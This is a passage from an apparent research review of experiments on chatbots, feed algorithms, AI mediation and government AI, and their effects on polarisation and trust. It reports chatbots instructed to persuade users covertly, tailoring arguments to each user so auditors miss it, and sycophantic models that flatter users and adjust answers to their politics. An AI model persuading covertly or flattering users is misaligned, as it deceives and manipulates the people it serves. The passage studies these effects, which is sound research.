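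People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 SD respectively. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion therefore has a commercial cost, and that a company trying to persuade more forcefully would lose more customers. This deterrent would be weaker for a government whose citizens have to use its chatbot to claim a benefit.

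Discovering covert steering may harm social cohesion more than the steering itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a short warning about partisan bias made people resist a chatbot that was telling the truth. People who learn that a chatbot has been trying to influence them for months could well lose confidence in the company behind it, in other chatbots and in any public body that uses one. Velez and colleagues did not test this. Their participants had agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, so finding out would have surprised them less than it would surprise the public.

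Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by repeatedly sending the same questions and checking whether the answers change. This may not be enough, because the chatbot in this experiment argued for UBI with some users and against it with others, depending on what each already believed. An auditor with a blank account might see neither argument, and would have to pose as users with known opinions.

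Several aspects of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should move readily, paid people to keep chatting and added features that steered them towards economics. Other aspects made it harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, which had worked well in the British survey experiments. They had planned a second survey four weeks later to see how much of the effect lasted, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

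### The Meta election studies

Feed algorithms have been tested for much longer than chatbots. In the second half of 2020, 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month, and an algorithm ordered the posts they saw. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around that year's presidential election. The first results, published in July 2023, showed almost no detectable effects on polarisation.

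Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the algorithmic one. Over three months, these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Neither their issue polarisation nor their affective polarisation changed significantly.

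Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear only from those who agree with them. They found that the median American user got about half of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15% from sources on the other side. They then cut the like-minded share from 54% to 36% for three months for a random half of 23,377 users. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any measure, and most estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

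In another experiment, the researchers hid all reshared posts. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that this also left polarisation unchanged and had no detectable effect on trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence. These four outcomes are closer to social cohesion than opinions on policy are.

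The dispute over these studies is about how Facebook's algorithm was working at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The studies therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing unusually little untrustworthy content. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues calculated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but the emergency measures may account for much of that difference.

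This criticism weakens the null result on polarisation less than it weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and they acknowledge that the emergency changes and the experiment did not cover exactly the same dates. But if the changes also made the algorithmic feed less inflammatory, the experiment would have missed some of the harm the usual version does. Guess and colleagues had noted that a different ranking system might have given different results.

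Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed as its observer, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, according to Iyer. Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no money from the company.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Later researchers found ways to work without a platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepts a user's feed on X and reorders it within about three seconds. They described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

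The extension used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and distrust of other people. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer in the summer of 2024. After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

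After a week of seeing 91% fewer hostile posts, participants rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-point thermometer than the comparison group did. Participants who had seen 23% more hostile posts gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

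Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation, but they took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the change would last. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no significant difference in either. The estimates are also imprecise, as the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

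The experiment also provides evidence about the theory, put forward in the 2022 LessWrong essays, that a feed designed to hold attention will favour the most divisive posts. Political posts attracted more likes and reposts than other posts, so an algorithm that rewards engagement probably does show people more political posts, including hostile ones. But hostile posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, and hiding or adding them did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they reposted. This suggests that a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement.

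A larger and longer experiment supports that conclusion. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports on 9,386 desktop users whom researchers assigned either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. The alternatives changed what people saw on three platforms at once for six months around the 2024 election. Together they reduced affective polarisation.

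### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues designed their own rankings, so their experiment shows what a feed can do but doesn't measure the effects of X's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

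Turning it on shifted people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Turning it off changed none of these opinions. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported.

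The asymmetry seems to come from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who had newly switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after turning the algorithm off. The chronological feeds of these participants contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. They were older and better educated on average, and although adjusting for such differences did not alter the result, they may also differ in ways nobody measured.

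This finding casts doubt on reading the Meta studies as evidence that Facebook's algorithm does not shape opinion. If an algorithm's influence persists after a user stops using it, Guess and colleagues could have found no effect from turning Facebook's algorithm off even if it had shaped opinion for years. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook entirely, and so lost contact with the accounts they followed, did find political effects. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced polarisation.

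The shift in opinion may have widened the divide over policy. The algorithm favoured conservative content for users of every party, but opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and barely changed among Democrats. The sample was too small to confirm this pattern. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, so the slant does not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, ordered it.

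The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take far longer than several weeks to change. That would explain why policy views changed but affective polarisation did not. It fits less well with the results of Piccardi and colleagues, who changed feelings towards the other party in a week.

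### Why the results on hostility differ

| Experiment | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Newest posts first | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | X's algorithm on or off | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Hostile posts moved down or added | Lower with fewer hostile posts, higher with more |
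| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Lower |

Neither the length nor the size of the experiments explains this pattern. Nyhan and colleagues had enough participants to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02 SD. The 2.1-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found would be about 0.08 SD if ratings have an SD of 25 degrees, so Nyhan and colleagues would probably have detected an effect that large on Facebook.

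A better explanation is the content that people stopped seeing. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts. Nyhan and colleagues removed posts based on who had written them. Most of those posts had nothing to do with politics, and the uncivil share of what people saw fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. For example, a relative's holiday photographs count as like-minded content if the relative votes the same way, but hiding them is unlikely to improve anyone's view of the other party. But the studies also differed in platform, year and participants. Piccardi and colleagues excluded users whose feeds were less than 5% political, while political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw.

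### What experiments on individuals miss

These researchers all changed the feed or chatbot of a few thousand people and left the rest of society as it was. This makes the comparison fair, but it hides any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose a feed algorithm cools people's feelings towards the other party by 1 degree through the posts they see, and by another 4 degrees because newspapers and candidates have become nastier to do well on the platform. A researcher who moves half the participants to a chronological feed changes only the posts. Both groups still read the same newspapers and hear the same candidates, so the researcher measures a difference of 1 degree and misses the other 4.

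The comparison is also imperfect because, as Iyer notes, people on Facebook's chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked, so some of its influence reached them indirectly. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that three months with a different feed cannot reveal the effects of a decade with the old one, although they found no sign that the effect of changing the feed depended on how long people had been on Facebook.

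Experiments on individuals can also overstate what a change would do if everyone experienced it. If X hid hostile posts from all its users, the people who write them might reword them to get past the language model, or move to another platform. Some readers might follow. When Guess and colleagues moved users to a chronological feed, those users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. A covert chatbot that persuades a few thousand users unopposed might have less effect across a country if a rival ran one too, or if journalists found the hidden instruction and published it.

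Researchers could capture more of these effects by assigning whole groups of friends, or whole towns, to the same feed. They would need the platform's help to do this, because a browser extension reaches only the people who install it. Even a town is too small to show how national parties or broadcasters would adapt. Comparing countries, or the years before and after a technology spreads, can capture such changes, but researchers cannot easily separate the effect of AI from the many other differences between countries and years.

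Researchers also need to know what the platform is doing during an experiment. They commonly publish their own plans in advance so that they cannot adjust the analysis to suit the results, but platforms do not usually publish theirs. The public still does not know the exact timing and effect of most of Meta's 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew it was being studied could alter its algorithm to look better. They want platforms to disclose major changes consistently, and see the European Union's Digital Services Act as one way to give independent auditors the access they need.

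## Experiments on AI and hostility between political camps

Most of the persuasion experiments measured whether a chatbot persuaded people of its view. A smaller group measured how firmly people held their own views afterwards, how they felt about the other party, or whether they were willing to make up after a quarrel. In several of these experiments, chatbots that agreed with people hardened their views or made them less conciliatory, while chatbots that spoke for the other side made people feel warmer towards it, although this warmth mostly disappeared within weeks.

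### Agreement and extremity

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot when it had no special instructions, and a control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three more topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare), as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

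Compared with the control group, an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and a challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The agreeable chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A company that toned down the compliments but still chose facts to suit the user would therefore make its chatbot less pleasant without making it less polarising. Users might not notice the slant, since participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

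These changes are small and concern the strength of opinions rather than hostility. They also depended on instructing the chatbot to agree, and it is less clear how much ordinary chatbots reinforce beliefs. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used software posing as users with different politics and found that the chatbots adjusted their answers to each user's apparent ideology. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when people tried to work out a hidden rule behind some numbers, a default GPT chatbot behaved just like one told to supply confirming examples.

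But sycophantic advice does not always drive people apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also reports an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then consulted an ordinary chatbot, consulted one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without AI.

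The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than they did without AI. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than having no AI. In a prediction survey, 82% of the 249 researchers expected AI advice to push people apart.

A likely reason is that a slanted answer still contains facts and objections the user had not considered, and that people discount flattery they expect. This is more reassuring about everyday decisions than partisan ones, since people may have a party loyalty to defend when they discuss abortion, but few do when they choose an investment.

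### After a quarrel

Cohesion also depends on how people settle private conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

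The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with a chatbot, which either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who received endorsement felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference.

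Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. So some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more conciliatory, rather than from endorsement making them less so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a sycophantic chatbot made participants no more likely to blame the other person than a neutral one did, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective. But if people take neutral replies as approval, this comparison understates the harm.

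In their three-week main experiment, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

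### Why users keep choosing agreement

Cheng and colleagues worry that training on users' ratings could make models more and more sycophantic. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so if agreement earns better ratings, the next model will agree more, attract more returning users and collect more ratings of the same kind. This could happen even if nobody at the company wanted a sycophantic product. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

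However, the loop may have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, users found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and tests of 102 other models showed no rise in sycophancy over time. People seem to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that argues, but they don't seem to want ever more agreement. Market pressure may therefore keep sycophancy near its present level. Chatbots would still be far more approving than a human adviser, and any company whose chatbot challenged its users would be at a disadvantage.

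### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

Psychologists have long argued that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice, but political conversations do not reliably do so. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a predictable argument with an opponent teaches people nothing new about the other side. A conversation should help more if the other person holds an opinion unusual for their party. Such people are hard to recruit, but researchers can give a chatbot any combination of party and opinion.

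In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their view. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then played a supporter of their own party or the other party, and agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges. The table compares the other three combinations with the one in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed. The warmth gap, the usual thermometer measure of affective polarisation, averaged 47.5 degrees before the conversations.

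| Chatbot's role | Warmth gap (degrees) | Main reason for the change | Satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagrees | −3.1 | Cooler towards own party | −0.80 |
| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 | Warmer towards other party | −0.28 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.0 | Warmer towards other party | −0.71 |

The disagreeing ally narrowed the gap mostly by making people like their own party less, which does little for trust between the camps. The agreeing opponent is more promising, because people's ratings of the other party rose by 4.3 degrees. These participants also thought the two parties' positions on their issue were 9.6 points closer together on a 100-point scale, although their own opinions did not change. The effect of the disagreeing opponent is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who correctly understood the chatbot's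 position.

When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had disappeared. The only lasting change was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw themselves as further from their own party on the issue.

In Kim and colleagues' study, the agreeing opponent took its opinion from the participant, regardless of what the other party's voters thought, so some participants may have replaced one mistaken impression with another. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) instead told chatbots to answer as a typical member of the other party, and checked whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Democrats initially thought that the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. The Republican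 chatbot was less supportive than real Republicans but closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses, which became more accurate after ten minutes with it.

In a separate experiment with 679 Democrats, those who had talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 degrees, compared with 17 among those who had discussed cats and dogs or played a video game. This effect also faded. After 1,104 other Democrats had a five-minute conversation, their ratings were at first almost 10 degrees higher than the comparison group's, but a week later they were only 1 degree higher, a difference that chance could explain.

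Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot made people more willing to talk to a real opponent. After a conversation about immigration or about cats and dogs, 1,069 partisans chose between spending three minutes talking to a real supporter of the other party and spending them reflecting on their own death. Of those who had talked with the chatbot opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others.

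### Debate or discussion

The format of a conversation may matter as much as which character the chatbot plays. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue with a GPT-5.1 chatbot about issues such as postal voting and trade unions. Some participants defended their own view, while others argued against it. The chatbot always took the opposite side, and either debated to win or looked for common ground. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone.

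Among people who defended their own view, the gap between how they judged their own side and the other side narrowed by 0.34 SD after a debate and 0.27 SD after a discussion, which was not a significant difference. Among those who played devil's advocate, discussion reduced the gap by 0.26 SD more than debate did.

Overall, people who defended their own view became less hostile than those who played devil's advocate. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on research on classroom debates. They suggest that the devil's advocates had little reason to reconsider when an eloquent chatbot was arguing for what they already believed. An exercise that works between pupils may therefore fail with a chatbot that argues better than they do.

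Other results were less encouraging. Among people who defended their own view against the chatbot, support for democratic norms fell by 0.35 SD relative to those who defended it in an essay. This may overstate the harm, because 44% of participants started with the highest possible score and could only go down. Political intolerance fell in the first session but had returned to its earlier level two weeks later. The gap between the two sides had also widened again by then, though a new topic made the comparison inexact. Measuring only feelings towards the other side, immediately after the conversation, would have missed these results.

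### The Habermas Machine

AI can also mediate between people in a group. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported the first large test of AI that writes a joint statement for a group. They called their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In the experiments, 5,734 UK residents, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

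Each member first writes a short opinion in private. One language model uses these opinions to draft many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then holds a simulated election, using a rule that prevents very similar drafts from splitting the vote. Members rank the leading statements and privately criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

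To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

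Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side of an issue. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement increased after people deliberated through the AI mediator, but not when they simply exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers found the same in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

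Like Kunievsky's measure, this score does not show whether members like or trust each other more. It also does not distinguish dissenters who were persuaded from those who got tired of disagreeing.

### Minority views and direct contact

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI mediation disadvantages people with minority views. Support for the majority's position increased after deliberation. Outside judges found the AI's statements better than the human mediators' at capturing the majority's view, and no different at including the minority's. But the revised statements incorporated the minority's criticisms.

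A statement can mention dissenters and still leave out much of what matters to them. Suppose two members of a group of five strongly oppose lowering the voting age, and the final statement supports a trial in local elections while noting that "some members have concerns". An official who reads only the statement cannot tell that two of the five members dissented, or that they would have preferred no trial.

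Other critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The benefits ministry's choice of metric raised the same problem. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine also gives participants no information about the issue. A group that shares a mistaken belief may therefore agree on a statement that repeats it.

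*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the machine's aim more modestly. It defines common ground as statements that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. An AI mediator could also restate people's opinions to help others understand them, without seeking agreement. This would answer part of the criticism, because the disagreement would remain visible.

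The loss of direct contact may matter more for cohesion. Members of these groups write privately to a machine and read its summary, so they never see an opponent listen, hesitate or concede a point. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) instead presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion demand so much attention. This could bring in many people who would never attend an assembly, but they would have even less contact with each other.

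### The same tool with different instructions

A chatbot that can reduce hostility when instructed to is a tool of social engineering. Rathje and colleagues made people's attitudes more or less extreme by changing the chatbot's instructions. Piccardi and colleagues similarly made people's feelings toward the opposing camp warmer or colder by reordering a social media feed.

Even depolarisation can favour one side. Suppose a governing party controls a popular chatbot and has it pose as a political ally who disagrees with the user, but only when talking to opposition voters. If those voters reacted like Kim and colleagues' participants, they would feel cooler towards their own party. The government would have weakened its rival, and could truthfully report that affective polarisation had fallen. To detect this, an auditor would need separate ratings of each party and a record of who had received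 which conversations.

Because the effects fade so quickly, a single conversation can do only limited good or harm. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest building chatbot opponents into news apps, social media or civic tools, where people could talk to them repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would produce lasting warmth. If they did, whoever ran the system would need continuing access to the public, and a later owner or government could use that access but give the chatbots different instructions.

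Some distrust is warranted, such as distrust of party leaders who have tried to overturn an election. A chatbot that accurately portrays such a party's ordinary supporters could correct unfair views of them, but it could do harm if it also made people less wary of the leaders.

### What consent and disclosure would change

Researchers told participants more in some of these experiments than in others. Tessler and colleagues' participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Zhu and colleagues told participants they were collecting data to train AI, and revealed their interest in polarisation only afterwards. They had a scientific reason for waiting, since people who know what an experiment is for may give the answers they think the researchers want. A platform or government that wants to change how citizens feel about each other does not have this reason to hide its purpose.

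Telling people that they are dealing with AI seems to do little to protect them from sycophancy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted advice less when they thought it came from AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. When a chatbot plays a political opponent, telling people that it is AI may even help. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that people disliked a three-minute conversation with a human opponent as much as 9.65 minutes of contemplating their own death, but disliked the same conversation with an AI opponent only as much as 5.06 minutes of it. The researchers think people find it easier to discuss a disagreement when no human is there to judge them.

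Revealing the purpose might have a larger effect, though the evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite research in which telling participants an experiment's purpose left its results largely unchanged. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read that a chatbot was biased against their party resisted it more. Citizens might accept a conversation meant to improve their view of Republicans if a university offered it, but reject it from a Republican government.

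Asking for consent would also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. Any agreement reached without these people would represent the public less well. A voluntary chatbot might also miss the most hostile partisans. They may have the most to gain, since Lira Luttges and colleagues found that the little warmth that remained after a week was concentrated among the most extreme participants.

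Being open about a chatbot's purpose may be worthwhile even if it reaches fewer people. Someone who chooses to talk with a simulated opponent, knows why it exists and can stop at any time is taking part voluntarily, as in a debating club. A platform that inserts the same conversation into a news feed takes that choice away and risks a backlash if users find out. Researchers could test the effects of openness by randomly varying whether people learn the chatbot's purpose and sponsor, then comparing how many agree to talk and how their feelings change.

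## Experiments on government use of AI and public trust

People can ignore a chatbot that argues with them, but they have to live with the results when officials use AI to process their tax returns or benefit claims. To study how this affects trust, researchers usually describe an agency to survey participants, vary who or what makes its decisions, and ask how much participants trust the agency or the government. People tend to like AI that makes a service faster, but they turn against it when they read that officials cannot check it or that citizens cannot challenge it.

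### Delegating to something nobody can fully monitor

Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose work it cannot fully monitor. A homeowner who hires a builder can see the finished wall, but not whether the builder skimped on the insulation behind it. The builder knows more about the work and may have other priorities, so the homeowner relies on inspections, references and the threat of withholding payment. Voters have the same problem with politicians, and politicians have it with officials.

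Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat an AI system as one more agent in this chain. Software has no motive to shirk, but biased training data or a badly specified goal can still lead it to produce results its principal does not want. They also draw on earlier work about a dilemma between competence and control. A principal wants a capable agent, but may be unable to spot or overrule the mistakes of one whose expertise far exceeds its own.

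They use this theory to derive three problems, which they call assessability, dependency and contestability. If the benefits ministry cannot find out why its model rejects certain claims, its decisions are hard to assess. If the ministry has also dismissed the caseworkers who used to handle claims, it depends on the model and cannot easily return to the old method when the model goes wrong. And if a rejected claimant's appeal goes back to the same model, the decision is hard to contest. The problems can make one another worse, because a ministry without experienced caseworkers has nobody to hear appeals.

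### The British experiment

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to these problems. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK whose age, sex and politics roughly matched the population's. Each participant read three short scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions, and saw one of five randomly assigned versions of each. One version described human officials or judges, who were often slow or inconsistent. Another described AI that did the job faster and more consistently. The other three repeated the praise for the AI, and each added a paragraph about one of the three problems.

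After each scenario, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements about trusting the government and about losing control over its decisions. The first row of the table gives the average ratings for the human version, and the other rows show the differences from those averages.

| Scenario | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
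| Efficient AI | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| Efficient AI that the state depends on | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| Efficient AI that citizens can hardly challenge | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| Efficient AI that nobody can understand | −0.55 | +1.29 |

Describing the government's AI as efficient raised trust by 0.36 SD, as the researchers had predicted, but it also strengthened the feeling of lost control by 0.25 SD. A pre-test with 301 other people suggests a reason: many readers apparently suspected that the government would depend on AI even when the text didn't mention it. The favourable description alone increased agreement by 0.81 points that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, about half as much as the paragraph written to raise that worry.

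When the scenario described a problem, trust fell below its level in the scenario with human officials, even though participants had read about the same benefits. The added paragraph lowered trust by about 1 point (roughly 0.7 SD) compared with the efficient version. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI, while 45% of those who read about human officials wanted it to use more.

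The welfare results were less clear. Taken alone, the welfare scenarios about dependency and contestability lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points compared with human officials, and chance could explain either difference. The human version described waits of four to six weeks and delays that caused hardship. Participants may have thought so poorly of that service that even a flawed AI system did not seem much worse.

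### What the wording adds

The scenarios were worded negatively. In the tax version about contestability, the system becomes "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". In the dependency version, the AI has already made systematic errors that the remaining staff could not explain. The opacity version includes accusations that the system favours some groups over others. Participants were therefore reacting to dependency combined with errors, or to opacity combined with suspected bias. A plain statement that few people understand the software might have had a much smaller effect.

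The experiment also did not test human officials who gave no reasons and ignored appeals. Such officials would probably have lowered trust too. The results therefore show that people object to government they cannot hold to account, but not how much of the objection is to AI. Researchers could separate the two by including such officials in the experiment.

The rise in trust may also partly reflect the wording of the questions. One of the two trust statements was that the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI made decisions quicker. They were also rating an imaginary country immediately after reading about it. The effects of persuasive conversations faded over weeks and months, and a reaction to one paragraph could fade too. The effects of a real scandal might last longer, because newspapers and courts return to it.

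### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues fear what they call "failure by success." In this scenario, an agency introduces AI for routine work, the service improves and trust rises, so the agency gives the AI more to do and lets experienced staff go. The problems become obvious only when an error affects thousands of people and nobody left in the office can explain or correct it. By then, going back would be slow and expensive.

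Going by the experiment's figures, trust would rise from 3.21 to 3.72 and then fall to 2.70 once people noticed the dependency. But the researchers compared reactions to different scenarios and did not follow the same people over time. After years of prompt tax refunds, people might forgive a serious error or feel even more deceived.

An agency can also avoid this sequence by keeping enough trained staff to check its AI, hear appeals and take over in an emergency. Its service can then be faster without the agency becoming dependent on the AI. But it will save less money, which is often a reason for buying the system, and a finance minister who counts only the first year's costs will see the extra staff as waste.

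*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* reports an experiment in which participants judged proposals for government algorithms that differed in several features. Participants found an algorithm more acceptable if the government notified the people affected, explained its decisions, offered a hearing and kept a human supervising. Accuracy mattered most to their judgments of efficiency, but the policy area mattered most to their judgments of fairness and acceptability. A ministry that responds to complaints about unfairness with a more accurate model may therefore be addressing the wrong concern.

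### Personal experience and new information

Failure by success depends on people who benefit from AI becoming more willing to let the government use it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested a version of this idea on American online workers, in an experiment summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). The workers learned that either an algorithm or a human manager had judged their suitability for a $3 task. Some got that task, and others unknowingly got the same work for $1.

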